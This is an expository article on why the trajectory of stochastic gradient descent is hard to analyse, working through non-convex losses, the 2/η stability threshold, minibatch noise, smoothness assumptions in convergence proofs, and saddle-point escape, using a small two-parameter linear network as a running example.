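# Why the path of stochastic gradient descent is hard to analyse: non-convexity, finite steps and minibatch noise

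## What are the three difficulties, and why do they not separate?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the basic method for training neural networks. A neural network computes an output from an input and many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A loss function measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones on a set of training examples. At each step, SGD picks a few examples at random, finds the direction in which changing the parameters reduces the loss on those examples fastest, and moves the parameters a short distance in that direction. Popular optimisers such as Adam refine the same rule.

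The update rule for stochastic gradient descent fits in two lines, but its path is very hard to predict. The loss surface is not convex (it is not a single bowl), the steps have a finite size, and the random choice of examples makes every step noisy. Mathematicians have good tools for each of these difficulties, but a tool for one usually assumes that the other two are absent.

### The update and its idealisation

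Write θ for the vector of all parameters, ℓᵢ(θ) for the loss on example i, and L(θ) for the average loss over the whole training set. One step of SGD is

θ_next = θ − ηg, where g is the average of ∇ℓᵢ(θ) over a random minibatch of B examples.

The factor η is the step size, or learning rate. Full-batch gradient descent (GD) uses all the examples at every step, so g equals the true gradient ∇L and the steps are not random. In SGD, the difference g − ∇L is the minibatch noise. It averages to zero over random batches, and its covariance matrix Σ describes how much it varies in each direction. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei note in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) that Σ shrinks in proportion to 1/B when the examples are drawn independently. Σ also changes with θ.

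If the step size η shrinks towards zero while the number of steps grows to match, the path of GD becomes a smooth curve, called gradient flow, that obeys dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). One step of GD corresponds to a time η along this curve. Many exact results about training hold only for gradient flow, because calculus applies directly to a smooth path.

The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of L, describes the curvature of L. Each eigenvector of H is a direction in parameter space, and its eigenvalue is the curvature along that direction. The largest eigenvalue is the sharpness S.

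### Two versions of the list

Beneventano (2023), in *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement*, writes that the geometry of the loss landscape, the discretisation and the noise determine the path. Each breaks a standard assumption. The loss landscapes of neural networks are not convex even locally, and they contain spurious local minima and many saddle points, where the surface rises in some directions and falls in others. Without a global description of the surface, a mathematician can only follow the path locally, and a local result may have no bearing on where the path ends.

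The classical tool for analysing discretisation is backward error analysis, which finds a modified flow that follows the discrete steps more closely than gradient flow does. It usually needs small steps. Most analyses require the step size multiplied by the number of steps in an epoch (one pass through the data) to be much smaller than 1, but Beneventano calculated this product for common image-classification set-ups and got values from 0.004 to 470. The noise is also hard to analyse. It is not Gaussian, it vanishes wherever the network fits every example, and it is not independent from step to step, because practitioners shuffle the data and use each example once per epoch.

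Two years earlier, Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima*, called the difficulty "threefold" and gave nearly the same list: discrete time, noise that depends on the current parameters, and a landscape that is non-convex and flat in some directions. They thought very few works dealt with all three at once, and built a small example of what can happen when all three are present.

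In this example, a model has one parameter w, and its loss on a data point x is ½xw², where x is 1 or −1.2 with equal probability. The average of x is −0.1, so the average loss is −0.05w², which has its maximum at w = 0. GD and gradient flow move away from this maximum from any other starting point. SGD with η = 1 and one data point per step updates w to w − xw. Drawing x = 1 sets w to exactly zero, where it stays, and drawing x = −1.2 multiplies w by 2.2. The probability that w is still nonzero is 1 in 1,024 after ten steps and tends to zero with more steps, so SGD reaches the maximum with probability one.

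By contrast, the average of w over many runs grows by 10% per step, because the rare surviving runs are enormous (2.2¹⁰ is about 2,656). Anyone who tracked the expected path would conclude that SGD escapes. The example is a deliberate worst case, and SGD is trapped only for step sizes between about 0.17 and 1.38. Below that range it escapes, as GD does. Ziyin and colleagues' comparison with a continuous-time analysis suggests that noise of constant size would not trap it either. Trapping therefore requires the hill, a large enough step, and noise that fades at the top.

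### The threshold 2/η

The effect of step size is easiest to see with no noise and the simplest possible landscape. Take one parameter and the loss ½hθ², a parabola with curvature h > 0 and its minimum at zero. The gradient is hθ, so one GD step gives

θ_next = θ − ηhθ = (1 − ηh)θ.

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηh. If ηh is below 1, the error shrinks steadily. If ηh is between 1 and 2, the factor is negative but smaller than 1 in size, so the iterate jumps across the minimum at each step but still gets closer to it. If ηh is above 2, each jump lands farther from the minimum than the last, and GD diverges. The critical curvature is therefore h = 2/η.

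Gradient flow has no such threshold. Over the time of one step it multiplies the error by e^(−ηh), which lies between 0 and 1 for every positive curvature. For ηh = 0.1, gradient descent's factor of 1 − ηh is 0.900 and gradient flow's is 0.905, so the flow is a close approximation. For ηh = 2.2 the factors are −1.2 and 0.11, so the error grows under gradient descent and shrinks under gradient flow.

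On a quadratic loss with many parameters, GD moves along each eigenvector of the Hessian as it would on a one-dimensional parabola, so it is stable only if the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue, is below 2/η. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, illustrate this with curvatures of 20 and 1. At η = 0.09 the threshold is about 22, and GD converges in both directions. At η = 0.11 the threshold is about 18, so GD still converges along the direction of curvature 1 but diverges along the other.

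This matters in practice because neural network training often reaches the threshold. Cohen and colleagues found that full-batch GD on neural networks typically drives the sharpness up to 2/η and holds it there while the loss keeps falling. The product of step size and sharpness is then about 2, which is where gradient flow and GD differ most clearly.

### One noisy step

Now put the noise back and let the landscape be anything smooth. A Taylor expansion of the loss after one step gives

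L(θ − ηg) = L − η∇Lᵀg + (η²/2)gᵀHg + terms of order η³.

Write g = ∇L + ξ, where ξ is the minibatch noise, and average over the draw of the batch. The noise has mean zero, so it drops out of the term in η and out of the cross terms in gᵀHg. What remains of it is the average of ξᵀHξ, which equals tr(HΣ), the trace of the product of the two matrices. In words, tr(HΣ) adds up, over the eigenvectors of H, the curvature times the variance of the noise in that direction. The result is

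E[L(θ − ηg)] = L − η‖∇L‖² + (η²/2)(∇LᵀH∇L + tr(HΣ)) + terms of order η³.

The term −η‖∇L‖² is the decrease in loss that gradient flow would also produce. The term with ∇LᵀH∇L is GD's overshoot on a curved surface, the same effect that produced the threshold 2/η. The last term, (η²/2)tr(HΣ), combines step size, curvature and noise. It is zero if the surface has no curvature or if each step uses the full batch. Where the curvature is negative along the noisy directions, as it can be near a saddle, the term is negative and noise lowers the expected loss.

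At a single point one could still do the accounting. Doubling the batch size halves tr(HΣ) and leaves the other terms alone. But SGD takes its next step from a different point, with a different gradient, Hessian and Σ, and the position of that point depends on all the terms together. After a few hundred steps two runs with different batch sizes sit on different parts of the surface, and a difference between them is no longer a pure effect of noise. (The standard convergence proof avoids the trouble by bounding the curvature in advance, an assumption that fails for neural networks.)

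The expansion is still useful. Choosing η to minimise the expected loss gives a best step of ‖∇L‖² / (∇LᵀH∇L + tr(HΣ)), which grows with the batch size at first and then levels off. McCandlish and colleagues used the ratio of the two terms in the denominator to predict the largest batch worth using. Their predictions, mostly based on a simplified ratio without the Hessian, were right to within an order of magnitude on tasks whose useful batch sizes ranged from about 20 examples, for a small image autoencoder, to over 10 million, for agents that played the video game Dota. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) applies the same expansion to the training of large models. McCandlish and colleagues acknowledged that the analysis is strictly local, since it describes the best next step and not the best path. They also found that their measure of noise depended on the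 learning rate, so even the measurement mixes the effects of finite steps and minibatch noise.

The number 2/η signals instability in GD, but in SGD noise alone can produce it. When the expected gain and expected loss in the expansion are equal, the ratio (∇LᵀH∇L + tr(HΣ)) / ‖∇L‖² equals 2/η. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, point out that this ratio is near 2/η whenever SGD oscillates, whatever the cause. For example, on a parabola with curvature 1, where the gradient noise has variance s² and η is below 2, the error settles into random fluctuations of variance ηs²/(2 − η). This is also the average of ‖∇L‖². The average squared minibatch gradient is larger by s², which makes it 2s²/(2 − η). Dividing this by the average of ‖∇L‖² gives exactly 2/η, although the curvature is constant and may be far below the threshold.

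### A model with two parameters

Take the smallest network in which all three effects appear. It has one input x, two parameters u and v, and the output uvx, so it is a linear network with one hidden unit. The loss on an example is ½(uvx − y)². Inputs satisfy E[x²] = 1, and y = x unless stated otherwise, so the network has to learn uv = 1. The average loss is

L(u, v) = ½(uv − 1)².

*Gradient Descent Converges Linearly to Flatter Minima than Gradient Flow* (Beneventano and Woodworth, 2025) studies this loss with any number of hidden units, and *The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026) studies this two-parameter case.

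Even this simple landscape is non-convex. The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have zero loss, but the origin, halfway between them, has loss ½. The origin is a saddle, since the gradient there is zero and the Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and −1. The minima form the hyperbola uv = 1. At each minimum, the Hessian has eigenvalue zero along the curve and u² + v² across it, so the sharpness is u² + v². The sharpness is smallest, at 2, where u = v, and it grows without limit as one parameter becomes large and the other small.

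All these minima give the same function, and gradient flow can rest at any of them. GD can settle only at those with sharpness below 2/η, which is 20 for η = 0.1. The minimum (5, 0.2) has sharpness 25.04, so a small error there grows by a factor of about 1.5 per step and changes sign each time.

On the curve of minima, the imbalance u² − v² determines the sharpness, which equals √((u² − v²)² + 4). Under gradient flow, du/dt = −(uv − 1)v and dv/dt = −(uv − 1)u, so u² and v² both change at the rate −2(uv − 1)uv, and the imbalance stays constant. The starting point therefore determines which minimum training reaches, regardless of the speed of travel.

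Now take one real step of SGD. Let r be the average of x(uvx − y) over the minibatch. The minibatch gradient is (rv, ru), and the step gives

u_next = u − ηrv, v_next = v − ηru.

Square both and subtract. The terms in η are −2ηruv in each square, and they cancel. This is the conservation law of gradient flow again. The terms in η² do not cancel, and they leave

u_next² − v_next² = (1 − η²r²)(u² − v²).

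The identity holds exactly for every batch and step size. As long as |ηr| is below √2, each step shrinks the imbalance and moves the path towards flatter minima.

With full batches r is uv − 1, which goes to zero as GD fits the data, so the imbalance stops shrinking. For example, from u = 3, v = 1, where the imbalance is 8, gradient flow ends at a minimum with imbalance 8 and sharpness 8.25. GD with η = 0.1 has r = 2 at the first step, which multiplies the imbalance by 0.96. At the second step r is 0.12 and the factor is 0.9999. The run ends with imbalance 7.68 and sharpness 7.94. Beneventano and Woodworth show that this is the general pattern when GD converges quickly: the squared errors have a modest sum, so the imbalance falls only modestly. Slower convergence reduces the imbalance more.

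SGD without label noise ends the same way. If y = x for every example, then r is uv − 1 times the batch average of x², so r is zero for every batch once uv = 1. The network then fits every example exactly, which is called interpolation.

With label noise, y = x + ε, where ε is random with variance σ², and no choice of u and v fits every example any longer. At uv = 1 the batch average r still fluctuates around zero with variance σ²/B, and each step shrinks the imbalance by a fraction of about η²σ²/B. With η = 0.1, σ² = 1 and B = 1, that is 1% per step, so the imbalance falls by a factor of e in about 100 steps. It drops from 7.68 to about 2.8, which lowers the sharpness from 7.94 to about 3.5. With B = 32, the same drop takes about 3,200 steps.

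The estimate holds uv at 1, but the noise also makes uv fluctuate, which adds to r² and raises the rate. Hofmann derived a corrected rate of η²σ²/(1 − η) for small noise near u = v, which gives about 90 steps here. The factor 1/(1 − η) does not appear in small-step theories. Both figures are rough because the noise here, σ² = 1, is not small.

At a minimum of the loss, the noise points along (v, u), which is also the steep direction, so the term in the one-step expansion that can raise the loss becomes (η²/2)(σ²/B)(u² + v²)². With the same η and σ², and B = 1, one step raises the expected loss by about 0.02 from the flattest minimum and by about 0.34 from the gradient-flow endpoint, where the sharpness is 8.25. The parameters determine both the curvature and the size of the noise, so both change as SGD moves the parameters.

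### What each idealisation loses

The average of r² over batches is the squared mean (uv − 1)² plus the variance due to sampling. Gradient flow drops both terms, and GD keeps only the squared mean. The usual stochastic differential equation (SDE) for SGD, a gradient flow driven by continuous random noise, keeps only the variance. Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2023), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, applied this SDE to the same network and found that the imbalance decays at a rate of η/B times the sampling variance. This matches the noise part of the exact identity but omits the part due to finite steps alone. The direction of the noise matters as well as its size. When they ran GD with artificial noise of equal strength in all directions, the imbalance diverged, because such noise has a component along the curve of minima, where nothing pulls the parameters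 back.

When η is small, these effects are a small correction over a short run, but they can add up over a long one. *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) proves that, for quantities like u² − v² under SGD with a constant step size, the departure from the gradient-flow value grows at most like η² times the number of steps. The constants were small in the paper's experiments, but η² times the number of steps reaches 1 after 1/η² steps. In the running example that is 100 steps, which is when the imbalance has fallen by a factor of e.

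The answer thus depends on which limit one takes first. If the number of steps is fixed and η shrinks toward zero, SGD keeps the imbalance it started with. But with label noise and η fixed at any small positive value, the imbalance goes to zero if training runs for long enough. Ziyin and colleagues conclude that SGD at the end of training is not a small perturbation of GD, no matter how weak the noise is.

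Real networks have no exact identity to rely on, so the choice of approximation matters more. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) argues that the standard noise model with continuous random forcing does not reproduce the discrete updates at a finite learning rate. Schmid and Murray (2026), in *Stochastic learning flow*, trace the problem to the product of step size and curvature. Refined SDEs include finite-step corrections as a series in that product, but the series breaks down when the product is of order one, as it commonly is when GD trains networks. None of these equations contains the instability that occurs when the curvature reaches 2/η. Theories of GD at that threshold do contain it, but most of them are deterministic. In November 2026, Schmid and Murray wrote that the literature still lacked a continuous-time account of the spread of the parameters that includes both finite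 steps and minibatch noise without expanding in that product, and they set out to supply one.

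## Why does the standard convergence proof not cover neural network training?

The one-step expansion of the loss depends on the Hessian H and the noise covariance Σ at the current point, and both change as SGD moves. The standard convergence proof bounds each with a constant that holds everywhere, which lets it cover a non-convex loss, finite steps and minibatch noise together. But neural network losses have no such constants, and even where the proof applies, its conclusion is modest.

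### The descent inequality

The proof assumes that the gradient is Lipschitz continuous, which means that for some constant β

‖∇L(θ) − ∇L(θ′)‖ ≤ β‖θ − θ′‖ for every pair of points θ and θ′.

For a loss with continuous second derivatives, this is equivalent to the curvature being at most β in size at every point and in every direction. Optimisation theorists call such a loss β-smooth. The proof also assumes that the minibatch gradient g equals ∇L on average, and that the average of ‖g − ∇L‖² is at most some constant s² everywhere.

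Because the curvature is at most β, the loss after a step cannot be higher than a parabola of curvature β would make it:

L(θ − ηg) ≤ L − η∇Lᵀg + (βη²/2)‖g‖².

Now average over the draw of the batch. The middle term becomes −η‖∇L‖². The average of ‖g‖² is ‖∇L‖² plus the variance of the noise, which is at most s². The result is the descent inequality:

E[L(θ − ηg)] ≤ L − η(1 − βη/2)‖∇L‖² + βη²s²/2.

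If η ≤ 1/β, the bracket is at least ½, so a step lowers the expected loss by at least (η/2)‖∇L‖², less the noise term. Add up T such steps from a starting point θ₀. The loss cannot fall below its lowest possible value L*, so the total decrease is at most L(θ₀) − L*. Dividing by ηT/2 gives

average of E‖∇L‖² over T steps ≤ 2(L(θ₀) − L*)/(ηT) + βηs².

The first term shrinks as training goes on, but with a fixed step size the second remains as a floor set by the noise. For a long run of known length T, the best fixed step size is proportional to 1/√T, and the whole bound then falls like 1/√T. Halving the typical length of the gradient therefore takes 16 times as many steps.

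If the average squared gradient norm over the steps is small, SGD has visited at least one point where the gradient is small, but nothing more follows about where the path went. In the two-parameter network with loss ½(uv − 1)², GD from (1, −1) keeps v equal to −u and multiplies both by 1 − η(1 + u²) at each step. For η = 0.1, that factor starts at 0.8 and rises towards 0.9, so the path converges to the saddle at the origin, which satisfies the bound as well as any minimum does. The bound also doesn't distinguish a minimum with sharpness 2 from one with sharpness 2,000.

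### Testing the assumptions on the two-parameter network

This network's minima can be arbitrarily sharp, so the loss is not β-smooth and no fixed step size is safe everywhere. For example, GD with η = 0.1 might start at (10, 0), where the loss is ½ and the curvature is about 100. Its first three steps go to (10, 1), (9.1, −8) and about (−50, 59), and the loss at the third point is over 4 million.

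The variance of the minibatch noise is also unbounded. With label noise of variance σ², the minibatch noise at a minimum has variance σ²(u² + v²)/B, which is proportional to the sharpness. Without label noise, the variance still grows with u² + v² away from the minima, unless x² is the same for every example. A common weaker assumption lets the variance grow with the loss and the squared gradient. With label noise this assumption also fails, because along the curve of minima the loss is constant and the gradient is zero while the variance grows without limit.

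The assumption that g equals ∇L on average is the safest of the three. It holds if SGD draws every batch independently, but not under the usual shuffling.

### Letting the curvature grow with the gradient

In 2019 Jingzhao Zhang and colleagues proposed a weaker condition, now known as generalised smoothness:

‖H‖ ≤ L₀ + L₁‖∇L‖.

Here ‖H‖ is the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue of the Hessian, and L₀ and L₁ are constants, not values of the loss. Tyurin (2025) explains in *Toward a Unified Theory of Gradient Descent under Generalized Smoothness* that the condition became popular because Zhang and colleagues had observed that the norm of the Hessian in modern networks rises linearly with the norm of the gradient.

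The proof survives if GD takes smaller steps where the gradient is large. Suppose that ‖H‖ ≤ ℓ(‖∇L‖) for some increasing function ℓ. Tyurin derives the step size

η = ∫₀¹ dv / ℓ((1 + v)‖∇L‖).

For constant ℓ this is 1/β, the textbook value. For the linear rule and a large gradient it is about 0.69/(L₁‖∇L‖), so the parameters move about 0.69/L₁ however large the gradient is. The common practice of gradient clipping, which caps the gradient's length, has much the same effect. Zhang and colleagues introduced their condition to analyse clipping.

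The linear rule fails for some simple functions, such as −log x, whose curvature grows with the square of its gradient. Theorists have therefore replaced it with rules that bound curvature by a power of the gradient norm, and then by an arbitrary increasing function ℓ of that norm.

No version of the condition holds for the two-parameter network. At each minimum (n, 1/n) the gradient is zero and the sharpness exceeds n², so ℓ(0) would have to be at least n² for every n, which is impossible because ℓ(0) is a single finite number.

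Switching to the logistic loss used for classification, log(1 + exp(−uv)), does not help. Tyurin considers this loss for the same network with one training example. At points with uv = −1 and large v, the gradient grows like v and the curvature like v², which breaks the linear rule. Tyurin suggests using a power of two or more instead, but that rule fails at the points v = e^c, u = ce^(−c), where uv = c. At c = 5 the gradient has length 0.99 and the curvature is about 146. At c = 10 the gradient has length 1.00 and the curvature is about 22,000. The curvature keeps growing with c while the gradient length stays near 1, so again no ℓ is large enough.

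Patel and Varner (2024), in *Recent Advances in Non-convex Smoothness Conditions*, proved a similar result for deeper linear networks used for binary classification. With four or more layers of weights, at any width, no power of the gradient norm bounds the Hessian. Their simplest case has four weights and the loss log(1 + exp(−w₁w₂w₃w₄)). At the weights (1/n, 1, 1, n log n) with n = 10,000, the gradient norm is about 9 and the Hessian norm is over 800,000. The gradient is still Lipschitz near each point, with a constant that depends on the point, but this condition is too weak for a convergence proof. Patel and Varner cite constructed losses that satisfy it on which standard methods, including GD, diverge while the gradient stays away from zero.

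All of these counterexamples use very unequal weights. The linear rule does hold for the two-parameter network on the line u = v, because for large u the curvature grows like 3u² and the gradient like √2u³. Mu and Klabjan (2026), in *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness*, list a few cases in which others have proved such rules, including a deep linear network whose weights stay balanced in this way.

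### A condition that does hold, and its price

Mu and Klabjan bounded the curvature in terms of the size of the parameters rather than the size of the gradient. For a network with D layers and smooth activation functions, they proved that the gradient changes between two points by at most the distance between them times a polynomial of degree 2D − 2 in the parameter norms, times a factor that depends on the loss. The two-parameter network makes this plausible, because its curvature is never more than 2(u² + v²) + 1.

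If the step size shrinks as the polynomial grows, the loss falls at every step of full-batch GD. The parameters may diverge, but Mu and Klabjan showed that they do so slowly enough for the smallest squared gradient in T steps to fall at least as fast as 1/T^(1/D). The theorem holds for any width, data and starting point.

The guaranteed step sizes are tiny. For the two-parameter network with inputs of 1 and −1, the formula gives a first step size of about 7 × 10⁻⁶ from (3, 1). GD with η = 0.1 from the same point lowers the loss from 2 to 0.007 in one step. The guaranteed rate also worsens quickly with depth. Halving the bound on the squared gradient takes 4 times as many steps with two layers and 256 times as many with eight. In experiments on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, Mu and Klabjan kept the form of the rule but tuned its constant. This converged faster and more stably than comparable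 constant step sizes, even with minibatches, which the theorem does not cover.

### Fits on a small language model

A smoothness condition that fails on parts of the loss surface may still hold along the path that training takes. Riabinin, Shulgin and colleagues (2025) tested a version of generalised smoothness with separate constants for each layer in *Gluon*. They trained NanoGPT, a language model with 124 million parameters, for 5,000 steps with Scion, an optimiser that moves each layer by a fixed distance per step. At each step they divided the change in each layer's gradient by the distance the layer had moved, and fitted L₀ + L₁ times the gradient norm to these ratios.

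The fits were close. L₀ was about zero in every layer. L₁ was about 70 in the transformer blocks, which make up the body of the model, and 1.3 in the embedding layer, which turns words into vectors. When L₀ is zero, the theory's recommended step length is 1/L₁, which is 0.014 for the transformer blocks and 0.77 for the embedding layer. Earlier researchers had found values of 0.018 and 1.08 by tuning, and Riabinin and colleagues presented the match as evidence that their theory has predictive power.

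Minibatch noise alone could produce this match. The two gradients in each comparison came from different minibatches. If they consist mostly of independent noise of similar size, their difference is about √2 times as long as either one, whatever the curvature. Dividing that difference by the fixed step length t gives a curvature estimate of √2/t times the gradient norm, so the fit gives L₀ = 0 and L₁ = √2/t. For t = 0.018 and t = 1.08, √2/t is 79 and 1.3, close to the fitted 70 and 1.3. The recommended step 1/L₁ would then be t/√2, which is near the tuned value t because it is computed from t.

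*Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (Shulgin, 2026) extended the tests. A single constant per layer fitted much worse than the linear rule, and the pattern persisted in GPT-2 models with about 355 million and 774 million parameters. In a run with the optimiser AdamW, L₁ was again 20 to 30 times smaller in the embedding layer than elsewhere. Shulgin now claims only that the fits give the right ratios between layers, which is weaker than the claim in *Gluon*. Noise would also make the linear rule fit better than a constant, because the estimate would rise and fall with the length of the gradient. The AdamW run doesn't rule this out, because it used the same comparison between two batches.

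Riabinin and colleagues also trained a small image network with full-batch gradients, which removes the minibatch noise. They found an L₁ of about 3 in most layers and 0.03 in the last. They had set the constant term L₀ to zero beforehand, so this test cannot show whether that term is needed.

Even if the fits are right, the theorem for noisy gradients does not apply to the NanoGPT run. It assumes noise of bounded variance and steps that shrink like k^(−3/4), where k counts the steps. After 5,000 steps they would be about 600 times shorter than at the start, but the run kept them constant. Shulgin allows longer steps with noisy gradients, but only by assuming that the noise never exceeds a fixed fraction, below 1, of the minibatch gradient's length. This assumption fails at a minimum that does not fit every example, because the full gradient there is zero and the minibatch gradient is all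 noise, which makes the fraction 1.

### Measurements along training runs

Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024), in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, avoided the two-batch problem by computing both gradients on the same minibatch. They trained the image network ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on the larger ImageNet dataset, and the language models BERT and GPT-2 on large collections of text. They ran each task once with SGD with momentum (which adds a decaying average of past gradients to the step) and once with AdamW, using tuned learning rates. They measured smoothness as how much the minibatch gradient changed over one step, divided by the length of the step. Any β that holds for the minibatch losses must be at least this ratio.

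With tuned learning-rate schedules, the measure stayed bounded but was often between 10³ and 10⁶. It also rose whenever the learning rate fell. With a constant learning rate, it usually dropped at the start, climbed, and then levelled off. On two smaller networks, Tran and colleagues found that it closely tracked the true sharpness.

They also tested whether the loss is nearly convex along the path, because a proof for convex losses guarantees much more than a small gradient. A convex loss lies on or above all its tangents. Between consecutive steps, the CIFAR-10 and GPT-2 runs met this condition on average, BERT training alternated between meeting and failing it, and ImageNet training failed it throughout.

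The convex proof needs more than this local property. It depends on the ratio of the sum of ∇L(θ)ᵀ(θ − θ*) to the sum of L(θ) − L(θ*), both taken over the run. This ratio is at least 1 for a convex loss, and a smaller positive ratio K weakens the convergence bound by a factor of 1/K. When measured with θ* set to the endpoint of an earlier run, the ratio stayed above 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and above 0.1 for BERT, so the convex argument could still work there with worse constants. For GPT-2 the ratio was negative, meaning that on balance the downhill direction pointed away from θ*. That doesn't necessarily mean the loss is hard to minimise, because the run may be moving away from θ* towards an equally good minimum. The two-parameter network, for example, has equally good minima at (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

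The most direct test of the descent inequality was the update correlation, which is the inner product of each step with the gradient at the point where the step ends, computed on a fresh minibatch. A negative value means the loss is still decreasing in the direction of the step at that point. The average was negative on simple convex problems but positive in almost every deep-learning run, even though the loss was falling. The exception was GPT-2 on one text dataset, where the average became positive when Tran and colleagues shuffled the data.

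The one-step expansion explains how the loss can fall while this correlation is positive. For plain SGD, to second order in η, the average correlation is

−η‖∇L‖² + η²(∇LᵀH∇L + tr(HΣ)).

It is positive when the ratio (∇LᵀH∇L + tr(HΣ))/‖∇L‖² exceeds 1/η, but the expected loss rises only when the ratio exceeds 2/η. Between those values, a typical step crosses the bottom of a valley and ends partway up the other side, lower than where it began. Noise alone can put the ratio in this range, just as it can push the ratio above 2/η, so the sign is not enough to tell whether curvature or noise is responsible. The runs used momentum or AdamW, so the formula applies to them only roughly.

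### Bounds that hold only along the path

As Riabinin and colleagues point out, proofs of this kind use the smoothness bound only between consecutive points of the path, so one could replace the global β with the largest value along the path. This works in the two-parameter network when GD starts from (3, 1). The curvature starts at 11.4 and ends near 8, so GD with η = 0.05 meets the condition η ≤ 1/β throughout, although the loss has no global β. Mu and Klabjan show more generally that if the parameters never leave a ball of known radius, GD with a small enough constant step achieves a rate of 1/T at any depth. But the radius depends on the path. In one of their runs, with two layers that shared weights, the parameter norm kept growing for 1,000 epochs although the loss had apparently converged.

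In real networks, the smoothness constant β along the path depends on the step size η. When a researcher lowers η to satisfy η ≤ 1/β, the path moves into regions of higher curvature and β rises. Full-batch GD typically ends up at the threshold β = 2/η, where the factor 1 − βη/2 in the descent inequality is zero. The inequality then no longer guarantees that the loss decreases, although the loss keeps falling in the actual run. A very small step size would avoid this if the curvature stopped rising before it reached 1/η, but a researcher can check that only after the run.

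Minibatch noise also makes the bound harder to check by measurement. The descent inequality averages over every batch SGD might have drawn, so the bound must hold between the current point and every possible next point. A measurement along one run covers only the next point SGD reached. The points it missed can dominate the average, as the rare surviving runs did in the one-parameter example.

Tran and colleagues tested a way to avoid needing a curvature bound by multiplying each update Δ by a random number drawn from the exponential distribution with mean 1. Integration by parts then shows that the expected change in the loss exactly equals the expected inner product of Δ with the gradient at the new point, for any differentiable loss that does not grow too fast. In GPT-2 runs with this randomised update, the running total of the inner products closely followed the measured change in the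 loss. The identity does not hold for ordinary SGD or AdamW, where the inner products stay positive while the loss falls.

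## What can be proved about where SGD goes on a non-convex loss?

Even with a bound on the curvature, the standard proof shows only that SGD visits a point where the gradient is small. On a convex loss, L(θ) − L* ≤ ‖∇L(θ)‖ · ‖θ − θ*‖ for any minimum θ*, so a small gradient at a moderate distance from θ* means the loss is nearly minimal. On a non-convex loss, the gradient can also be small near a maximum, a poor local minimum or a saddle, such as the origin in the two-parameter network.

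Two GD runs on a convex loss also never move apart if η is at most 2/β. But where the Hessian of a non-convex loss has a negative eigenvalue −γ, the distance between two nearby runs along its eigenvector grows by a factor of about 1 + ηγ per step. For example, two GD runs on the two-parameter network with η = 0.1 start 0.002 apart, at (1.001, −1) and (0.999, −1), and end 2.8 apart, at the minima near (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The first run takes about 100 steps to reach its minimum.

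The border between these two outcomes is the line u = −v, so knowing the starting point more precisely would tell us which minimum a run reaches. Larger networks may not have a border this simple. Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, trained a four-weight network by GD with a very large step size of 2.7, and measured how often two starting points within a distance ε led to different outcomes. This share fell as ε^0.08, whereas with a smooth border it would fall in proportion to ε. Halving it would therefore require starting points nearly 6,000 times closer together.

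Ly and Gong also trained about 500,000 larger networks. The one they studied most closely was an image classifier trained by SGD on handwritten digits with half the labels corrupted. They defined a network's outcome as the set of neurons that had vanished. The share of differing outcomes stayed the same over ten orders of magnitude in ε, even on hardware that gives exactly repeatable results. Networks with different outcomes can compute the same function, but when Ly and Gong compared the functions instead, starting closer together again barely reduced the differences.

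A theorem about SGD near one point need not determine where a run ends. A general guarantee that SGD reaches the global minimum quickly can't be expected either, since finding even an approximate global minimum is NP-hard in the worst case. Theorists have mostly tried to prove a weaker result, that SGD does not stay at saddle points.

### Escaping from a saddle

Fang, Lin and Zhang (2019), in *Sharp Analysis for Nonconvex SGD Escaping from Saddle Points*, proved the best-known result of this kind for plain SGD. With high probability, SGD reaches a point where the gradient norm is at most ε and no Hessian eigenvalue is below −√(ρε), where ρ limits how fast the Hessian changes. Such a point resembles a local minimum to within the tolerance. Reaching it takes about ε^(−3.5) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, so a tolerance ten times finer takes about 3,000 times as many steps. The step size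 must also shrink like ε^1.5. The standard proof needs ε^(−4) steps just to reach a small gradient, and many researchers had believed that SGD could not do better.

Fang and colleagues get the count by following SGD until it leaves a small ball around its current position. Each time it leaves within about ε^(−2) steps, the loss falls by at least about ε^1.5. The loss is bounded below, so this happens at most about ε^(−1.5) times. When SGD stays in the ball for that many steps, the average of its positions there is the point they are looking for.

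A proof must still show that SGD leaves the ball if the ball surrounds a saddle. Suppose that the lowest Hessian eigenvalue at the saddle is −δ, and that two copies of SGD use the same minibatches but start slightly apart along the corresponding eigenvector. The noise is nearly the same for both, so it mostly cancels in their difference, which grows by a factor of about 1 + ηδ per step. Soon at least one copy must leave the ball. The starting points from which SGD tends to get stuck therefore form a thin layer, because two points too far apart along the eigenvector cannot both be in it. If the noise in the first step is likely to knock SGD out of the layer, SGD is likely to escape.

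The "dispersive noise" assumption makes minibatch noise likely to push SGD out of the thin layer. Let s be the largest possible distance between a minibatch gradient and the true gradient, and let d be the number of parameters. A set is narrow along a direction if it contains no two points that differ by s/(4√d) or more in exactly that direction. The noise is dispersive if, at every point and for every direction, the minibatch gradient lands in any given set narrow along that direction with probability at most ¼. SGD then leaves the thin layer with probability at least ¾, and escapes in each round of about 2 ln(24√d/η)/(ηδ) steps with probability at least 0.3. The chance that it is still stuck after N rounds is at most 0.7^N.

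### Testing the assumption on the two-parameter network

Every minibatch gradient of this network is (rv, ru), where r is the batch average of x(uvx − y). At the origin, this gradient is zero for every batch, with or without label noise. The assumption fails there because a single point is narrow in every direction. It also fails away from the origin, because the gradient always lies on the line through the origin and (v, u), and that line has no width perpendicular to it.

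SGD that starts on the line u = −v stays there, just as GD does, because each step multiplies both parameters by 1 + ηr. The loss on this line is ½(1 + u²)², so SGD that starts on it can never get below ½, the loss at the saddle, however strong the minibatch noise is.

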